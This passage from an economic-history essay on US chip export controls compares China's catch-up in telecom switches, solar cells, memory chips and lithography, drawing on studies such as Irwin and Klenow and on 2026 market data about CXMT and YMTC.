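ETRI's engineers then connected Qualcomm's radio test system to the TDX-10, the largest of their own switches, and made the first call in April 1994. Korean companies had wanted the safer European standard, GSM, but the government made CDMA the national standard, which guaranteed a market for it. RCR Wireless reported that service began in Inchon on January 1, 1996, using LG equipment. Korea soon had about 4 million CDMA subscribers, more than 80% of the world's total, according to RCR Wireless' *CDMA Faithfuls Talk Future Technologies*.

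This is a real case of leapfrogging by a producer, but it depended on Qualcomm's consent. Lee explains that Qualcomm needed research money, engineers and a hardware manufacturing partner, all of which Korea could provide. Qualcomm also kept its patents, and Korean phone makers paid it about $2.63 billion in royalties over ten years, at 5.25% of the factory price for phones sold in Korea and 5.75% for exports, according to Fierce Wireless' *South Korea's CDMA phone royalties reach $2.63B*.

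Nvidia and TSMC have no comparable need for a Chinese partner. A small foreign company with an unproven kind of chip might need one, and such a partnership is probably the closest thing to the CDMA route still open to China. American companies and engineers would still have to follow the export rules.

### From Shanghai Bell to Huawei

China imported its first digital switch, Fujitsu's F-150, in 1982. Two years later it set up Shanghai Bell, a joint venture with a Belgian manufacturer, to make the S-1240 switch. The government wanted foreign companies to hand over technology in return for access to Chinese customers, a policy known as "trading market for technology". The best-known study of the results is Mu and Lee's *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up* (2005). According to Liu and Dalum's summary, it attributes China's catch-up to this policy, the spread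 of knowledge from Shanghai Bell to domestic companies, and the government's promotion of the industry.

Liu and Dalum are more sceptical about the joint ventures themselves. Foreign partners often controlled the board and kept the key technology, while the state-owned Chinese partners had little incentive to learn it. But knowledge still spread beyond them. Chinese engineers did 80% of the work of adapting the S-1240 to local customers' needs, and Shanghai Bell trained many more to maintain it. Lee notes that the successful research happened outside the joint venture, in local organisations that hired people from it or watched it closely.

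The first big success was the HJD-04, a switch that a military research institute in Zhengzhou developed with a state-owned equipment company and a factory in Luoyang. Its chief engineer had worked on the F-150 for years. The design combined ideas from the F-150, which had one central control system, and from the S-1240, which spread control across many processors. It also drew on recent advances in computer design. The team finished in 1991, and the switch went on sale at half the price per line of existing products.

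Two private companies, Huawei and ZTE, soon did better with their own switches. They sold first to small towns and villages, where foreign companies had made little effort, and then moved into the cities. The government helped by taxing imported equipment from 1996, urging local telephone administrations to buy Chinese equipment, and arranging credit for them. Domestic companies' share of the market rose from about 10% in 1992 to 43% in 2000.

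Chinese companies found it harder to catch up in mobile networks, because foreign companies had learned from losing the switch market and fought for this one, partly by cutting prices. In the early 2000s, four foreign companies still had about 90% of China's market for GSM equipment. By 2007, Huawei and ZTE together had only 13%, compared with 42% for the Swedish company Ericsson. But in 2009, the year China licensed its third-generation (3G) networks, Huawei and ZTE took 53% of the domestic market for 3G equipment.

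Li and colleagues used a computer simulation of the industry to test whether a new generation lets everyone start afresh, as that jump seems to show. The simulated companies invest in research, build up skills and sell to urban or rural customers. New generations helped the Chinese companies catch up only if skills from the previous generation remained partly useful. When each generation made all earlier skills worthless, the latecomers fell back to the beginning every time and never caught up. The Chinese companies also needed a large rural market to survive while they learned.

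The history supports the same conclusion as the simulation, and it is stronger evidence because Li and colleagues chose the simulation's settings to reproduce what happened in China. Huawei spent more than a decade on switches and GSM before it did well in 3G, and it sold 3G networks abroad from 2004. By its own count, Huawei held 2% of the patents essential to GSM, 6% of those for the main European 3G standard and 15% of those for 4G. It overtook Ericsson in total sales in 2012, nearly 30 years after Shanghai Bell began.

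Chinese chipmakers also carry experience from one process node to the next, and customers with modest needs, such as companies that run small models, could support them as the rural telephone market supported Chinese telecom equipment makers. These similarities are a reason to take Chinese progress seriously, though they don't imply that it will be quick.

### What American restrictions did to Huawei

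By 2019, Huawei was the world's largest maker of network equipment and the second-largest maker of smartphones, but it still depended on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. In May 2019, the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies need a licence to sell it American goods or technology. New Huawei phones lost Google's apps, which made little difference in China but hurt sales in Europe.

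In 2020 the United States did more damage by extending the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC, which made the processors for Huawei's best phones, stopped deliveries in mid-September. Huawei's annual reports show that its two main businesses fared very differently.

| Revenue, billions of yuan | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
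| Consumer products, mainly phones | 483 | 243 | −50% |
| Equipment for telecom operators | 303 | 282 | −7% |

Part of the fall in consumer revenue came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. But Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get parts for its phones. The network business had a separate problem, because several governments were excluding Huawei from their 5G networks, though Chinese operators kept buying from it.

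The restrictions did the most harm to Huawei's phone business, where products turned over fastest. Phone buyers expect a faster processor every year, and Huawei needed many millions of these chips. Network equipment sells in much smaller numbers and changes more slowly, so a stockpile of chips lasts longer. If quick replacement gave a cut-off company a chance to start level, as the erosion argument suggests, the phone business should have fared better than the network business.

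Huawei later recovered some of what it lost. In August 2023 it released a phone with a main processor that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made on a 7-nanometre process. Huawei's consumer revenue reached about 339 billion yuan in 2024, still 30% below the 2020 figure. The restrictions reduced Huawei's sales for several years and gave SMIC a large customer that had no better supplier.

### How China came to make most of the world's solar cells

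Solar panels are stronger evidence that latecomers can catch up quickly. In 2004 Japan made about half the world's solar cells and China made less than 5%. By 2010 China made about 45%. The International Energy Agency's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) put China's share of manufacturing capacity in 2021 at 79% for purified silicon, 97% for wafers (the thin slices of silicon used to make cells), 85% for cells and 75% for finished panels.

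Gregory Nemet (2019), in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, describes the solar industry's history as a relay in which each country drew on the others' work. American laboratories developed the cell, Japanese companies found early uses for it, Germany created a mass market, and China built the factories.

Suntech was the first Chinese solar company to become large. Shi Zhengrong founded it in Wuxi in 2001, after returning from Australia, where he had studied under the solar researcher Martin Green at the University of New South Wales. He used money that the city government had raised from local state-owned companies. Suntech bought its production equipment abroad, some of it second-hand, and started its first production line in 2002.

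German subsidies created demand for solar panels. A 2000 law, which parliament made more generous in 2004, guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese companies exported nearly everything they made. They also raised capital cheaply, first from foreign investors (Suntech's share offering in New York raised about $400 million in December 2005) and later from state banks. In 2010 the China Development Bank offered solar manufacturers credit lines of roughly $30 billion, but they used only part of this.

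Chinese solar companies could not have caught up so fast without foreign machines. German, Swiss, American and Japanese suppliers sold complete "turnkey" production lines, installed them and guaranteed a stated output, so a new company could buy much of the industry's production knowledge in one contract. Purified silicon was the exception, because the established producers were reluctant to share their process. A shortage pushed its price above $400 a kilogram in 2008, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to learn the process anyway, though this took them longer than learning to make cells.

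The market's growth then made Japan's head start almost irrelevant. World output of solar cells rose from about 1.2 gigawatts in 2004 to about 24 gigawatts in 2010, or 65% a year. If all of Japan's 2004 factories had kept running at the same rate, they would have made 2.5% of the world's cells in 2010. Growth shrinks an inherited lead in compute in the same way, but in solar anyone with money could add capacity.

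Solar panels last 25 years or more, so customers rarely replace them. China still overtook Japan and Germany in solar panel production within a decade, which shows that catching up did not require a short product lifetime.

### Three cell designs and one leading country

The solar industry also offers a more direct test of whether new generations of technology reset competition, because manufacturers have changed the standard cell design twice since 2010.

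In any silicon cell, sunlight knocks electrons loose, and the cell has to collect them before they fall back into place and waste their energy as heat. Many of these losses happen at the back of the cell, where metal touches silicon. The three designs deal with that surface differently:

- In the aluminium back-surface field cell, the manufacturer covers the whole back with aluminium paste and heats it. Some aluminium enters the silicon and forms a layer that repels electrons from the metal.
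- PERC (passivated emitter and rear cell) adds an insulating film between the silicon and the metal. A laser opens small gaps in the film, so the metal touches only a small part of the surface.
- TOPCon (tunnel oxide passivated contact) puts an oxide film between one and two nanometres thick, and a layer of treated silicon, under the metal contacts. Electrons can pass through the film, but far fewer are lost at the metal.

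Each change raised efficiency by about a percentage point or somewhat more. Going from 20% to 21% means 5% more electricity from the same panel, frame, land and labour. Manufacturers that kept making the older cells soon had trouble selling them. According to the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, PERC cells made up about 86% of production in 2020, and TOPCon cells made up about 71% by 2024.

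China's rise happened almost entirely with the oldest of the three designs, the aluminium back-surface field cell. Japan's Sharp was the largest cell maker until Germany's Q-Cells passed it in 2007, and China's Suntech reached the top around 2010. The leading country therefore changed twice while the same design remained standard.

The standard solar cell technology then changed to PERC and later to TOPCon, but China kept its lead. Green's group in Australia had developed PERC in the 1980s, and German manufacturers were among the first to mass-produce it, but the industry did not return to Germany. Chinese companies bought the extra machines, added the new steps to their existing lines and expanded. Fraunhofer ISE, a German research institute, introduced TOPCon in 2013, and Chinese factories again adopted it on the largest scale.

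The ranking of companies did change. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013. LONGi became the largest panel maker in 2020, during the PERC years, and JinkoSolar, which had moved early to TOPCon, took the lead in 2023. A design change can hurt a company that has just spent heavily on the old equipment, but it did not hurt China as a whole because the new leaders could draw on the same suppliers, engineers and banks as the old ones.

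The solar record shows that a leading country can keep its position while both products and machines are repeatedly replaced, provided it keeps investing. This counts against the erosion argument, though China was the leader in these years and faced no restrictions on what it could buy.

### How Chinese companies learned to make the machines

The first Chinese production lines mixed imported machines with simpler domestic ones, such as furnaces and chemical baths. Local equipment makers started with these because they were cheap and mistakes did little harm. Foreign suppliers continued to provide the machines for harder steps, including depositing thin films and printing the metal contacts.

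Domestic suppliers had several advantages once the industry was large. Their customers were nearby and building new factories every year, so an equipment maker could install a machine, see what went wrong and improve the next one within months. Suppliers could also study the imported machines already in their customers' factories, and they charged much less. By around 2020, Chinese suppliers could equip an entire production line for PERC solar cells.

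The foreign suppliers had helped to create their own competitors. Centrotherm, a German company that had sold many turnkey production lines, filed for insolvency in 2012 after orders collapsed. Switzerland's Meyer Burger, a leading supplier of machines for making PERC solar cells, stopped selling standard equipment and in 2020 began making its own panels, without lasting success. In December 2022, the commerce ministry of China, which had entered the industry by buying foreign equipment, proposed restricting exports of the technology for making large solar wafers.

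This sequence is the best precedent for people who expect the chip controls to fail in the long run. Chinese chip factories also have a strong reason to try domestic machines, and the controls have strengthened it. But solar equipment makers learned in factories that already worked, because imported machines handled the steps that domestic ones could not. Where the controls keep out the only machine that can do a step, a Chinese supplier has to solve the hardest problem first, without a working production line to learn on.

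### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Western governments considered keeping digital switches from communist countries. Cocom, the committee through which they coordinated export controls during the Cold War, restricted some features. *Digital SPC Switching Technology* (Fischman and Jorstad, 1990), a study commissioned by the US Defense Department, concluded that control "may not be feasible". Large companies in the United States, France, Sweden, Japan, Britain and Germany were competing for exports to pay for their research, and a buyer could almost always insist on receiving the latest technology as part of the deal. China already had joint ventures making modern switches.

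| | Digital switches | Solar cells | Leading AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could China buy the newest equipment? | Mostly, from many competing suppliers | Yes, often as complete lines | No, neither the best chips nor the best machines for making them |
| What was hard to make? | The design and software; makers could buy the processors | Purified silicon, and later the thin-film machines | Almost every stage, including the processor and its memory |
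| Did rival governments withhold it? | Partly, and with little effect | No; they taxed finished panels | Yes, with some reversals |

The United States imposed tariffs on Chinese solar cells in 2012 and the European Union followed in 2013, both to protect their own manufacturers from cheap imports. Unlike the chip controls, these measures targeted imports from China, and neither the United States nor the European Union tried to stop its equipment makers from supplying Chinese factories. The tariffs reduced China's foreign sales for a while, but by then the Chinese government was creating a large market at home.

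The industries differ even more in how hard their products are to manufacture. The metal lines on a solar cell are about 30 micrometres wide, and factories print them through a screen, the way shops print T-shirts. The finest wiring on an advanced chip repeats about every 30 nanometres, a thousand times smaller. A small flaw that slightly reduces a solar cell's output can ruin a whole processor. Switch makers avoided this problem by buying their chips. Huawei could assemble a competitive switch from other companies' processors, but a company that wants to sell AI chips has to find a factory that can make them.

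In at least one case, access to a supplier mattered more than technical difficulty. Huawei could design an excellent phone processor in 2020, and TSMC was willing and able to make it until the American government forbade it. The order hurt Huawei so much because it had no comparable alternative to TSMC, whereas a Chinese buyer refused by Ericsson in 1990 would have gone to Siemens or Fujitsu.

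## Memory chips: leadership changes in a fast-moving industry

Memory chips are the closest precedent for AI chips. Both are made in the same kind of factory, and in the 1980s a new generation of memory replaced the last every three or four years. The lead passed from the United States to Japan in the early 1980s and from Japan to Korea in the 1990s. Supporters of the erosion argument can reasonably cite both changes, but they must also explain why Korea has kept the lead since.

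### DRAM and its generations

DRAM stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every bit many times a second, and it loses everything when the power goes off. Manufacturers named the early generations after the number of bits on a chip. Intel's first successful DRAM, in 1970, held about a thousand (1K). Each later generation held four times as many as the one before, going from 4K to 16K to 64K and eventually to 16M in the early 1990s.

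One company's 64K chip could replace another's in most computers, so buyers chose by price and reliability. A newcomer with a cheap, reliable chip could win customers quickly.

### How Japan passed the United States

Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, points out that leaders and latecomers in semiconductors both have to replace their facilities for each new generation. Because generations were short, the leader did not have the handicap that had trapped American steelmakers, so Japan had to overtake it some other way.

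When Japanese companies had nearly caught up on the 1K memory chip, American companies brought out the 4K, and the same thing happened with the 16K. In the late 1970s the Japanese companies began working on the 16K and 64K chips at the same time. They had a 64K chip in 1979, almost as soon as the Americans.

Japanese companies also put more of their research into manufacturing than into product design. In 1980 the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers. Chips from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one, and the Japanese chips were cheaper. Japanese companies were also quicker to move from three-inch to five-inch wafers, which have almost three times the area but are harder to process without faults.

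From 1973 to 1978, Japanese semiconductor companies spent 17.8% of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 12% for American ones. NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba were large electronics groups that could pay for memory factories with money from their other businesses during a slump. Most American memory makers sold little except chips, so they cut investment when chip sales fell. American companies' share of DRAM sales fell from roughly 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30% to about 75%. Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985.

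### How Samsung entered

Samsung, a Korean group that made televisions and other appliances, decided in 1983 to make DRAM. The Korean government thought a beginner should start with the 1K chip, according to Lee, but Samsung went straight to 64K. The industry was just moving to 64K chips, so if Samsung had started with older ones, it would have learned to make products that customers were about to abandon.

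Samsung bought much of what it needed. It licensed a 64K design from Micron, then a small American company short of cash, and manufacturing technology from Japan's Sharp. It also imported its machines, and as late as 1989 Korean chipmakers imported 97% of their equipment and 90% of their raw materials, according to Shin.

It also hired engineers who had worked for American chip companies. Song (2000), in *Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry*, traced 28 engineers who filed patents for American semiconductor companies and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. After the engineers moved, their new patents built on their former employers' patents more than similar patents did. The sample is small, but the result supports what the companies told Song in interviews, that these engineers mattered a good deal.

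Samsung sold its first 64K chips in 1984. By the next year, their price had fallen from about $4 to about 30 cents, well below Samsung's costs. Samsung kept building factories anyway and covered the losses from its other businesses. Because memory plants are slow to build, a company that starts one during a slump has new capacity when demand recovers.

In 1986, under American pressure in a trade dispute, Japan agreed to measures that restrained its chipmakers' output. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimates that the agreement had about the same effect on Japanese 64K and 256K chips as a 25% rise in costs. Prices recovered, and Samsung, which the agreement did not bind, began to make money.

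Samsung then copied the Japanese method of working on two generations at once, with the 4M and 16M chips. It moved the 16M from development to mass production in two years, while the established companies took three. It became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. Korea and Japan each had about 40% of the DRAM market in 1996, according to *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Mushkudiani, 2000). Korea passed Japan in memory chips as a whole in 1999.

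Shin objects to calling this "stage-skipping", because every newcomer misses the generations made before it entered. Samsung took the lead almost a decade after it entered, when it was making every generation and moving to the next one faster than its rivals.

### Measuring what experience is worth

Chipmakers learn mainly by raising their yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a generation as many as 90% of the chips could be faulty, and later fewer than 10%. Irwin and Klenow asked how much of this learning came from a company's own production, how much came from its rivals' production, and how much carried over to the next generation.

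Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data for 1974 to 1992 on the average price of each chip and the number sold by each of 32 companies. The data covered seven generations, from 4K to 16M, but left out companies such as IBM that made memory only for their own products. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs in three steps.

1. They assumed that each company chose its output to maximise profit, given what its rivals were producing. The cost of making one more chip is then c = p(1 − s/1.8), where p is the price, s is the company's market share and 1.8 measures how strongly demand responds to price. If the price is $10, a company with 18% of the market has a cost of $9. Strictly, this is the cost after subtracting what the company expects to save later by learning from that chip.
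2. They measured experience as E = O + αH + γA. O is the company's own output to date, H is the output of its rivals at home, and A is the output of its rivals abroad. If α and γ are 0, companies learn only from themselves. If both are 1, a rival's chip teaches a company as much as one of its own.
3. They estimated how fast costs fall as experience grows, using c = vE^β, where v differs between companies. Each doubling of experience cuts costs by 1 − 2^β, so a β of −0.32 means a cut of 20%.

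Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled, with estimates for individual generations ranging from 10% to 27%. Both α and γ averaged about 0.3, so a company learned roughly three times as much when it made a chip itself as when a rival made one. It learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Japanese companies learned no faster than others, although some observers had attributed their success to faster learning.

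Companies can gain a lot of experience from their rivals, who together make far more chips than any one company. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips of a new generation, including 10 million by a leader and 1 million by a newcomer. If companies learned only from their own production, the newcomer's costs would be about twice the leader's. If α and γ are 0.3, the leader's experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million chips and the newcomer's is 1 + 0.3 × 99 = 30.7 million, so the newcomer's costs are only about 6% higher.

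Irwin and Klenow could not tell how this knowledge spread, but they suggest joint ventures and engineers who changed jobs or traded information with one another. Where the controls cut off such contacts, a Chinese company may learn less from the leaders than these estimates imply.

### When old experience stops helping

Irwin and Klenow then tested whether experience with one generation lowered costs in the next. The effect was large enough to matter in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. In most of the others it was close to zero. This weak carryover fits with the high turnover among companies. Seven entered the market with the 64K chip and five left, and at 256K four entered and three left.

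Weak carry-over favours newcomers because everyone begins the next generation near the start of the learning curve. This finding of weak carry-over is probably the best statistical support for the erosion argument. Irwin and Klenow concluded that "any gains from promoting the industry may be short-lived".

But their estimates leave out several advantages that a leader might keep. The term v captures anything that keeps a company's costs consistently below its rivals' within a generation, including earlier research. If a company used what it learned from the 4M chip to design a better process for the 16M, the benefit could be counted in v rather than as carry-over.

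The data also cover only companies that sold these chips, and those companies could generally buy up-to-date machines. The results therefore don't show what happens to a company that can't buy them.

Other research found more lasting benefits from experience. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its data without power, and found that learning commonly carried over between generations. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes rising yields to deliberate work by engineers, not simply to the number of chips a factory has made. If so, cumulative output is an imperfect measure of what a company knows, and a skilled engineering team could be valuable for many generations of chips.

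### Why Taiwanese makers and Elpida fell away

Short chip generations give a late company another chance, but they make it expensive to be late. Suppose a new chip sells for $16 in its first year, $8 in its second, $4 in its third and $2 in its fourth. A factory for it costs $150 million, has no other use, and makes 10 million chips a year at a running cost of $3 each.

| | Starts on time | Starts a year late |
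|---|---|---|
| Earned in year 1 | $130 million | Nothing |
| Earned in year 2 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Earned in year 3 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Year 4 | Closes | Closes |
| After paying for the factory | $40 million profit | $90 million loss |

The late company then has to pay for the next generation's factory after losing money on this one.

Taiwan's main DRAM makers, Powerchip, ProMOS and Nanya, were often late to adopt new manufacturing processes. They could buy modern machines, but they licensed the processes from foreign partners, which usually started using them first. When DRAM prices collapsed in 2007 and 2008, the Taiwanese companies lost billions of dollars. The government tried to combine them in 2009 and failed. Powerchip switched to making chips for other companies, and ProMOS left the business. Nanya survived with help from Micron. It had 2% of the world market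 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

Germany's Qimonda chose the wrong design, putting its capacitors in trenches cut into the silicon while its main rivals stacked them on top. It had developed a promising stacked design by the time it went bankrupt in January 2009, but too late to use it widely.

Elpida failed even though its technology was not far behind its rivals'. NEC and Hitachi formed the company in 2000 by merging their DRAM businesses, and it took over Mitsubishi's in 2003. Elpida sold almost nothing except DRAM, so no other business could support it in a slump, and a strong yen raised its costs relative to those of its Korean rivals. It received a government-backed rescue in 2009 but filed for bankruptcy in February 2012. Micron bought it the next year, which was the main reason Micron's share of the memory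 market rose from 12.8% to 21.6%.

Long experience didn't keep the older companies in the market either. Of the 32 companies Irwin and Klenow studied, only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments sold all seven generations of DRAM, and none of the four makes DRAM today. A company had to keep up technically and pay for new plants every few years, even when business was bad.

### CXMT and ordinary DRAM

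By 2016 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made nearly all the world's DRAM. That year the Chinese city of Hefei and the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming started CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies). *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes how the company began with what Qimonda had left behind. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents, and its managers have said it also obtained 2.8 terabytes of technical documents. It also recruited a senior Qimonda engineer and people who had worked in Taiwan, Korea and the United States. In Korea, prosecutors have brought charges against some of Samsung's former staff, accusing them of passing its technology to CXMT.

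Hefei's investment funds supplied 80% of the money for CXMT's first phase and kept supporting the company through nearly a decade of losses. Elpida had no owner willing to support it for that long. CXMT's accumulated losses still totalled about 36.7 billion yuan after its first annual profit in 2025.

CXMT's technology is still several years behind the leaders'. Most of its 2026 output uses a process equivalent to the leaders' 1z, which Samsung introduced in 2019. The leaders have since introduced three newer processes, called 1a, 1b and 1c. Wang and colleagues estimate CXMT's cost per bit for DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, is more than 30% above the leaders'. They suspect its yield is still below the 85% to 90% normal for a mature process.

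CXMT's sales have still grown quickly. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from below 1% in 2023 to 10% in the second quarter of 2026 (Financial News, 2026, *China’s CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share*). In the third quarter it fell to 9%, compared with 38% for Samsung, 29% for SK Hynix and 21% for Micron (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

Demand from AI data centres has caused a severe memory shortage, and CXMT has profited greatly from it. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter was about $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, mainly because prices rose. CXMT expected a net profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion, for the first nine months of 2026 (Li, 2026, *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit*). That is more than three times its accumulated losses.

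These profits are weak evidence that CXMT has become competitive. If a unit of memory costs the leaders $1 to make and CXMT $1.30, they all profit at a price of $5, but only the leaders profit at $1.20. Still, CXMT can spend the profits on research and new factories. Wang and colleagues expect it to have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. CXMT gets less revenue per wafer than Micron, partly because it sells little of the expensive memory used in servers and has made much less progress with HBM.

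### YMTC and flash memory

YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, which stores data without power. It is closer to the leaders than CXMT is. Manufacturers can increase a modern flash chip's capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells instead of printing finer patterns. YMTC was mass-producing 267-layer chips by mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Server-Led eSSDs Hit 48% of NAND Shipments; YMTC Enters Global Top Three* (2026). SK Hynix had reached volume production of 321-layer chips about a year earlier, as I-Connect007's *NAND Flash Revenue Surged Over 20% in 2Q25* reports.

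YMTC was the world's third-largest supplier of flash memory by volume in the second quarter of 2026, with 14% of shipments. It ranked fifth by revenue because it sold mainly to makers of consumer devices, who pay less than data centres. Even so, its first-quarter net profit of 33.4 billion yuan exceeded its total from all previous years, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026). Wang (2026) reports in *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* that the company aims to become the world's largest supplier by the end of 2027.

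YMTC and CXMT have both advanced well past the limits in the American equipment rules of 2022. YMTC did so even though the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2022. It makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds them. This has helped it add layers with its existing equipment, according to *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (권, 2026). CXMT faced looser restrictions because it was not among the roughly 140 names Washington added to the Entity List in December 2024.

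The controls did not stop either company, but they may have slowed both. Limits on equipment could be one reason for CXMT's low yield. Nobody knows how far the two companies would have got without the controls.

### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a third Chinese memory maker, was also founded in 2016. The government of Fujian province backed its DRAM plant, which had a budget of more than $5 billion. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC was developing the plant's manufacturing process. Micron accused both companies of stealing its designs. In October 2018, before Jinhua had begun mass production, the United States put it on the Entity List. American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers within days, and UMC suspended its work.

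UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but by then the company had lost more than five years. It has never become a significant DRAM maker. In the second quarter of 2026, producers outside the top five together had about 1% of the market, according to Counterpoint Research.

Jinhua lost its technology partner as well as its suppliers, so its failure doesn't show the effect of equipment controls alone. The timing probably mattered a great deal, though, because a cut-off seems to do much more damage to a company still installing its first machines than to one already making chips. CXMT began production in 2019, so it had imported machines installed and three years of practice before the broad controls of 2022. Jinhua never had a working production line to learn on.

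### What the memory record implies for AI chips

DRAM has gone through more than a dozen generations since 1970, and the leading country has changed twice. It would have changed more often if every new generation gave all countries a fresh start. The leading company has changed more recently. SK Hynix was ahead of Samsung for the first three quarters of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*, before Samsung regained first place. Both companies are Korean, and together they had 67% of the market in the third quarter of 2026.

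The companies that overtook the leaders could buy current machines. Japan was building its own equipment industry but still imported about half its chipmaking equipment in 1980, and Korea imported nearly all of it. The newcomers that Irwin and Klenow counted in the 64K and 256K generations could also buy current machines. A Chinese AI chipmaker that can't buy the best machines is in a different position, even if its products go out of date just as quickly.

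AI chips are also harder to design and sell than ordinary memory. Shin notes that memory needs less design work than other types of chip, and that as of 2015 American companies had always led in microprocessors. Taiwan's TSMC has since passed Intel in manufacturing microprocessors, but it too could buy the newest chipmaking machines.

The controls do protect Chinese AI chipmakers from having to sell at prices that have already fallen, which ruined other latecomers. The late company in the factory example lost money for this reason. If its customers couldn't buy the leaders' chips, it might charge $16 in its first year and earn the full $190 million over three years. Short chip generations may therefore put fewer Chinese AI chipmakers out of business than they did Taiwanese memory makers, though the Chinese firms' customers would still be using older technology than the leaders' customers.

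## Lithography machines and the ways around them

Unlike the companies that overtook the leaders in memory chips, China can't buy the best lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes all of them and has never sold one to a customer in China. These machines work for decades, so replacing AI chips quickly does not reduce this part of the lead.

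### How lithography limits transistor density

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area.

The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

w = k × λ/NA

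where λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the machine focuses on the wafer, and k depends on the process. For evenly spaced lines, k can't fall below 0.25, and 0.28 is good in practice.

The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to increase the numerical aperture. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength.

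| | Immersion DUV | Standard EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Narrowest line if k is 0.28 | 40 nm | 11 nm |
| Closest repeating lines | every 80 nm | every 23 nm |

An EUV machine can print the 30-nanometre spacing of an advanced chip's finest wiring in one exposure, but a DUV machine can't.

Chipmakers can still make such patterns with DUV by multipatterning. They print widely spaced lines, etch them, and then print more lines in the gaps. Two exposures can reduce the spacing from 80 nanometres to 40, and four can reduce it to 20. Each exposure has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, takes machine time, and can introduce faults. If a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure ruins 1% of the chips, 90% survive with one exposure per layer and 67% survive with four.

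TSMC started making 7-nanometre chips with DUV multipatterning in 2018. It brought EUV into commercial use in 2019 and moved to 5-nanometre chips in 2020, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

### Inside an EUV machine

Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the light in a vacuum. It works in four steps:

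1. A generator releases droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, 50,000 of them a second.
2. A laser hits each droplet and turns it into plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off EUV light.
3. Mirrors collect the light and direct it onto a mask, a patterned plate that reflects the design of one layer.
4. More mirrors shrink this image and project it onto the wafer.

Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it. After eleven reflections, about 2% is left, so the light source has to be very powerful.

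An EUV machine weighs 180 tons and costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). It has more than 100,000 components. The German company Zeiss takes months to make some of the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers. ASML bought Cymer, the American company that developed the light source, in 2013. It also owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, and that subsidiary works only with ASML. ASML's contracts stop core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. A competitor would therefore need to find or create equivalent suppliers.

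### How ASML became the only maker

Japan's Nikon and Canon led the lithography business in the 1980s, after overtaking American companies. ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between the Dutch electronics company Philips and a smaller equipment maker. It sold its first commercial DUV machine in 1991, three years after Nikon delivered one for research.

ASML passed Nikon in the early 2000s, helped by a design that measured one wafer while printing another. It then moved quickly to immersion lithography and shipped its first immersion machine in 2004. Nikon followed, but Canon never became a significant supplier of immersion machines. By 2024 ASML had 98.7% of the immersion market and Nikon had the rest, according to figures that Low and colleagues cite.

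EUV took much longer. American chipmakers and national laboratories formed a development consortium in 1997, and ASML joined it in 1999. Nikon and Canon stayed outside, partly because American officials did not want to share the laboratories' research with Japanese companies. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006 and a full prototype in 2010, but its first machine for high-volume production came only in 2017. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going. Nikon built its own EUV prototypes but gave up without selling a production machine.

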